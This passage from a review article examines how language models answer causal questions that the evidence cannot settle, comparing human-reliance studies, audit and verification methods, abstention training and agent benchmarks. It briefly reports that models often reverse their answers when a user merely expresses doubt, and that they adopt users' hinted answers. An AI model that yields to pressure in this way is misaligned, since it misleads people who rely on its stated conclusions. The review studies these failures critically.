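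A film question has an answer, but for the playground survey the correct reply for everyone is that the evidence doesn't settle it. If the effect carries over, a chatbot that blames the games could persuade a parent who would otherwise have stayed undecided. The experiments also counted hesitant guesses such as "green?" as answers, so people may have kept more doubt than the table suggests. The AI's wording could also matter. In the human–AI collaboration study described earlier, people accepted far fewer wrong answers when those answers were hedged.

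### Explanations compared with probabilities

An explanation might help readers catch a mistake by showing them the reasoning, or it might make the mistake more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, but the type of explanation had no effect on their confidence.

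Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with probabilities. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

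The next two studies measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers for which a person found the right one. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Error recovery, visual puzzles | Error recovery, logic questions | Accuracy, logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | not listed | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
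| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | not tested | 36.2% | 55.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as those who read AI explanations, but the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The groups also saw answers from different AI systems, so the errors shown to one group may have been easier to spot.

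On the logic questions, taken from the American law school admission test, AI explanations did best. Cohen and colleagues report that the groups differed significantly in both error recovery and accuracy, but they give the same test statistic, 22.30, for both, which looks like a copying error. The advantage in accuracy is large and also appears in separate comparisons between the groups. The advantage in error recovery is less certain, and even with AI explanations people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

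The kind of question may account for the difference between the two tasks. A logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation, so a reader may be able to spot a bad argument. A student who reads that stress ruined her sleep can compare the claim with her memory of the day, but she can't check it using the sensor record.

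## Attempts to reduce the error

Readers often can't check a causal explanation themselves, so most remedies try to make the model, or a program around it, do the checking. Judging whether a remedy works requires knowing both how many missed abstentions it prevents and how many false abstentions it adds, but many studies report only one of these. The audit of students' sensor data, for example, found that bounded instructions reduced overreach by about 40%, but its rubric couldn't detect false abstentions.

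### What developers ask for

Anthropic publishes *Claude’s Constitution*, a description of how its Claude models should behave, and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". They want Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. They also count deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, and they warn against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

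OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why are violent games making my son aggressive?" contains such a premise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, reorganised around five values, on October 29, 2026. One of these values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

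Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Underdetermined causal questions are hard cases because more than one kind of reply can be defensible.

OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall on the company's own tests of compliance with its Model Spec, and OpenAI reports improvements in honesty and transparency. An overall score can't show how often a model names a cause without support or declines to name one that the evidence establishes.

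### Checking the answer against its own reasoning

Chang's Recursive Causal Audit tries to catch models that reason well and then give an answer that contradicts their reasoning. A judge, which does not know the correct answer, applies four checks to each reply:

- *Schema compliance*: the reply includes every required part.
- *Internal consistency*: no part contradicts another. A reply would fail if it blamed the severity of patients' illness for a correlation but left severity out of its causal sketch.
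- *Trace-output consistency*: the final label follows from the reasoning.
- *Hint non-dominance*: when a user pushes for an answer, the model may not adopt it if its own reasoning disputes it, even if the user happens to be right.

If a reply fails, the model tries again with a prompt that includes the judge's criticism and instructions to be highly skeptical, ignore the user's hints, and state its variables, causal sketch and assumptions. After three failures, the model must also state what further evidence would change its label. If all five attempts fail, the audit returns the one the judge criticized least severely. Frontier models needed 1.8 retries on average and GPT-3.5 needed 3.4. Since the judge examines every attempt, 1.8 retries means about 5.6 calls per question instead of one.

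The audit should catch a reply like GPT-4o's on chocolate and Nobel prizes, which accepted that national wealth explained the correlation but still endorsed the causal claim. It would not catch the reply "Players are more aggressive, nothing else separates them from the other children, so the games are responsible." The conclusion follows from the premises, and the unsupported premise that the children differ in no other way is consistent with the rest of the reply. Chang acknowledges that consistent but incorrect reasoning passes. The demand to name missing evidence might reveal that the premise lacks support, but the audit makes that demand only when a reply fails the first time.

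Besides the fall in GPT-5.2's "Conditional" answers, Chang reports that models under the audit moved towards accepting valid claims and rejecting flawed ones. He doesn't count missed or false abstentions, so the fall in "Conditional" answers could mean fewer false abstentions, more missed ones, or both.

He also didn't test the skeptical tone, the required structure and the remembered criticism separately. The retries alone could explain some of the change, since models often reverse their answers when someone merely expresses doubt. A comparison group that received the same number of retries without the judge's criticism would help settle this.

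### Voting and verification

A common way to improve answers is to sample several and keep the most frequent one. If a model blames the games in 70% of its replies, most replies in a sample of nine will blame them about 90% of the time. Voting would then give more parents the same unsupported explanation, and the agreement would make it look better established. In Kumar and colleagues' study, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, though the difference was not significant. Agreement could help when a model's mistakes vary from one prompt to another, but voting can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

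Voting can also fail when most of the samples are right. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, consider questions with several valid answers, such as which variables an analyst should adjust for. Suppose there are three measured variables and adjusting for any one or more of them removes the confounding. That makes seven valid answers. If they share 70% of the replies equally, each gets 10%, and the wrong answer "adjust for nothing" wins with 30%. In general, if M valid answers equally share a fraction ρ of the replies and one wrong answer gets the rest, the wrong answer wins in the long run whenever

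M > ρ / (1 − ρ).

Sampling more replies makes the wrong result more certain.

CALVER is a program that scores each reply on whether it uses the right graph, addresses the right question, proposes a valid method, records its steps in the required format, reports a result that recalculation confirms, and gives an answer that follows from that result. The program returns the reply with the highest score, or the first such reply if there is a tie, and doesn't use an answer key. If 60% of replies are valid, a perfect checker would find at least one valid reply among eight 99.9% of the time.

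On questions with several valid answers, CALVER chose a valid one in 42.1% of cases, compared with about 30% for voting, a reward model or the model's own confidence. When at least one of the eight replies was valid, it corrected 197 of voting's mistakes and introduced 54 new ones. Without the checks of causal validity, its success rate fell to 23.5%, so the improvement didn't come from rewarding tidy formatting. The models were fairly small and from 2024, and the program that chose the answers in this test applied the same rule as the one that graded them. CALVER also did better than voting, by 50.9% to 33.3%, in a test where the models had to work out the graph from a natural-sounding story and the grader used a hidden correct graph.

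Even so, CALVER would not help much with the playground survey, because it needs a causal graph, and the survey doesn't determine one. When nobody supplies a graph, the program checks each reply against the reply's own graph. A reply with a single arrow from games to aggression and a calculated effect of 0.6 could earn all six points. Vaidya and colleagues note that leaving out one confounding arrow can reverse a verdict even when the rest of the graph is nearly perfect. CALVER also needs at least one valid reply to choose from.

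Their figures measure how often the chosen answer is valid, so neither abstention rate is available. A version for underdetermined questions could use the complete identification algorithm to check whether replies of "not identifiable" are correct, if someone had already established the causal graph.

### Training models to abstain

The clearest training result on abstention comes from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which uses a reward called SURE that favours more efficient reasoning. Across four families of models, training with SURE raised abstention recall, the share of unanswerable tasks on which a model abstains, by 0.175 on average. This means the models abstained on between one and two more of every ten unanswerable tasks. The paper reports that the models maintained their ability to answer, which is encouraging, but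 counting how often they abstain on answerable tasks would be a stricter test.

These tasks omit information needed to solve them, so training on them may not help with the playground survey, which contains every number the calculation requires.

Vaidya and colleagues trained models on causal questions, but not to abstain. A version of Qwen 7B trained with a reward based on their checker gave a valid first answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 23.6% for both the original model and a version trained only on examples of the required format. The 3.9-point gain is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

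Generated cases such as those in CausalDS could supply the training questions, because a program can label each one as identifiable or not. The questions would have to include claims that a model should accept, which CausalT5K's intervention cases do not, or the model could learn to reject everything. Pairs of cases with the same numbers but different ways of assigning the treatment, like the two versions of the survey suggested earlier, would make rejecting everything fail half the time.

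### Taking the final judgment away from the model

When the evidence doesn't settle a cause, more evidence may be the best remedy. Roy and Parbhoo propose A-CBO, a method that selects which intervention to ask about and uses a separate program to choose between the candidate graphs.

They take the decision away from the language model because of the theorem described earlier, about hypotheses that a model represents almost identically. The descriptions of two graphs with 24 variables may share more than 99% of their words, but the graphs may predict opposite answers to a narrower yes-or-no question, such as whether C changes when someone disturbs A. Another possible advantage is that a program that keeps a numerical weight for each graph can't accidentally drop a rival or start to favor an explanation just for coming first.

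The language model first proposes candidate graphs, which all start with equal weight. A program then finds the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most, asks the model that question several times and takes the majority answer. It multiplies the weight of every graph consistent with the answer by 1 − η and the weight of every other graph by η, where η is the assumed chance that the answer is wrong. The program then rescales the weights to sum to one and repeats the process from the choice of question until one graph has much more weight than the others.

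Roy and Parbhoo claim that finding the right graph among n candidates takes at most log n / log((1 − η)/η) questions, rounded up, where η is the error rate of the answers. For 16 graphs and a 1% error rate, the formula gives one question, with at least an 84% chance of finding the right graph. That can't be correct, because picking out one of 16 graphs with yes-or-no questions takes at least four in the worst case, even if every answer is right. Their proof sketch assumes that each answer favours the true graph over every rival, but an answer doesn't favour it over a rival that predicts the same answer. The method can still work if the questions are well chosen and the errors are independent, but it will need more questions than the formula gives.

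A more serious problem is that the model answers the questions itself, and nobody carries out an intervention. Suppose the program gives the three playground stories equal weight and asks whether aggression would change if every child played. If the model answers yes and the program assumes a 10% error rate, the weight of the games story rises from 33% to 82%. A second yes to the same question raises it to 98%. The method has turned the model's guess into near-certainty without any new facts about the children. The proof requires the model to be right more than half the time, and the survey gives no reason to expect that here.

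Roy and Parbhoo tested A-CBO on Corr2Cause and on their own extension of it. They report that A-CBO matches specially trained models on the original and beats them by an average of 24% on the extension. Every correct answer in the extension is "no", so the second result can't show whether A-CBO also rejects supported claims.

### Which experiment separates the three stories

Real interventions would provide the evidence that the survey lacks. The three playground stories make different predictions about them:

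| Intervention | What to measure | Games | Temperament | Bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all children playing | Share who are aggressive | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Calm all children | Share who play | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| End all bullying | Share who are aggressive | 50% | 50% | 11% |

The first intervention separates the games story from the other two but doesn't distinguish temperament from bullying. If aggression stays at 50%, the school also needs one of the other interventions. Someone who gives the games story a probability of one half and the others a quarter each should start with the first intervention, because its result divides the probability evenly and so yields one bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits for either of the others. In practice, the school would assign the intervention to children at random and compare the groups. It could carry out the first two interventions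 without having thought of bullying, and if neither changed aggression, that would suggest looking for a hidden factor.

### Agents that run experiments

Several new benchmarks, including CausaLab and CausalGame, place agents in simulated worlds with hidden causes. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and 15 experiments to find out why its output had dropped. Each system has about 25 controls, and the researchers assigned their causal roles at random so that agents couldn't rely on background knowledge. Agents had to recommend a fix and explain which signals and controls mattered. A recommendation was accepted if the fix recovered at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the explanation was mostly right.

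GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The weaker models often failed to test a relevant control on its own. The two GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls, but they tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half of the systems.

Only 55% of the working fixes that agents found came with a correct causal explanation, so an engineer could see the output recover and reasonably but wrongly believe the agent's explanation. The errors include mistaking a correlated signal for a cause and getting the direction of a control's effect wrong. The benchmark gave agents no credit for saying that part of the explanation remained uncertain, so it measures wrong explanations but not the agents' confidence in them. It reports neither abstention rate.

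The systems with two independent causes are the most relevant to models' habit of settling on one cause. No model fixed more than 6% of them, and agents rarely recommended a fix for both causes. This could be due to a preference for single causes or to the difficulty of the search. A scripted procedure that ranks controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them couldn't solve these systems either. It fixed about 51% of all systems, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%.

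Some failures came from poor record-keeping. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave them the full history, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate by 13 percentage points. More evidence can therefore help an agent, but the agent still has to choose useful experiments and keep track of the results.

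### Auditing the assumptions

When experiments are impossible, as they often are, a causal claim rests on assumptions. An auditor can list these assumptions and check what evidence supports each one. For the playground survey, one assumption is that nothing influences both gaming and aggression. If a chatbot finds no support for that assumption, it could make its conclusion conditional on it.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built ARGUS, a tool that audits *difference-in-differences* studies. These studies compare how an outcome changed where a policy took effect with how it changed elsewhere. The comparison is sound only if the outcome would have followed parallel trends in both places without the policy. ARGUS checks this assumption and ten other features of a study. For each one, it searches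 the paper for relevant passages and uses a language model to assess whether they provide enough support. If it finds no relevant passage, it marks the feature "unknown".

To test ARGUS, the researchers wrote a short artificial study with good support for every point, then planted one flaw at a time. Using GPT-4o, ARGUS found eight of the 11 flaws, compared with two for a keyword search, and did not flag the same points in the clean version. In the three cases it missed, the researchers had deleted the supporting evidence, and ARGUS returned "unknown". A simpler version, which read the whole text and judged each point separately, found all 11.

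On 26 real economics papers, about 40% of ARGUS's judgments were "unknown". Zhang and colleagues then had two people assess five of the papers, for a total of 55 judgments. ARGUS had answered "unknown" in 22 of these, but both people found relevant evidence in 19 of the 22, so most of its abstentions were failures to find evidence that was there. Of its other 33 judgments, 25 rated the risk higher than the people did, and none rated it lower. ARGUS often treated a failed search as proof that a paper lacked support.

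A rule that lowered the risk rating whenever the search had gone badly increased exact matches with the human judgments from 8 of 33 to 25. However, the researchers had derived the rule from the same five papers, and always answering "medium" would have matched 26.

Making abstention optional didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers let a model assess a whole paper in one reply and told it to use "unknown" sparingly, it answered "unknown" in only one of 275 judgments. Changing the model altered the balance of errors again. In a larger set of planted flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 22 in which the text described a faulty method, but for 18 of them it also flagged the same point in the clean version.
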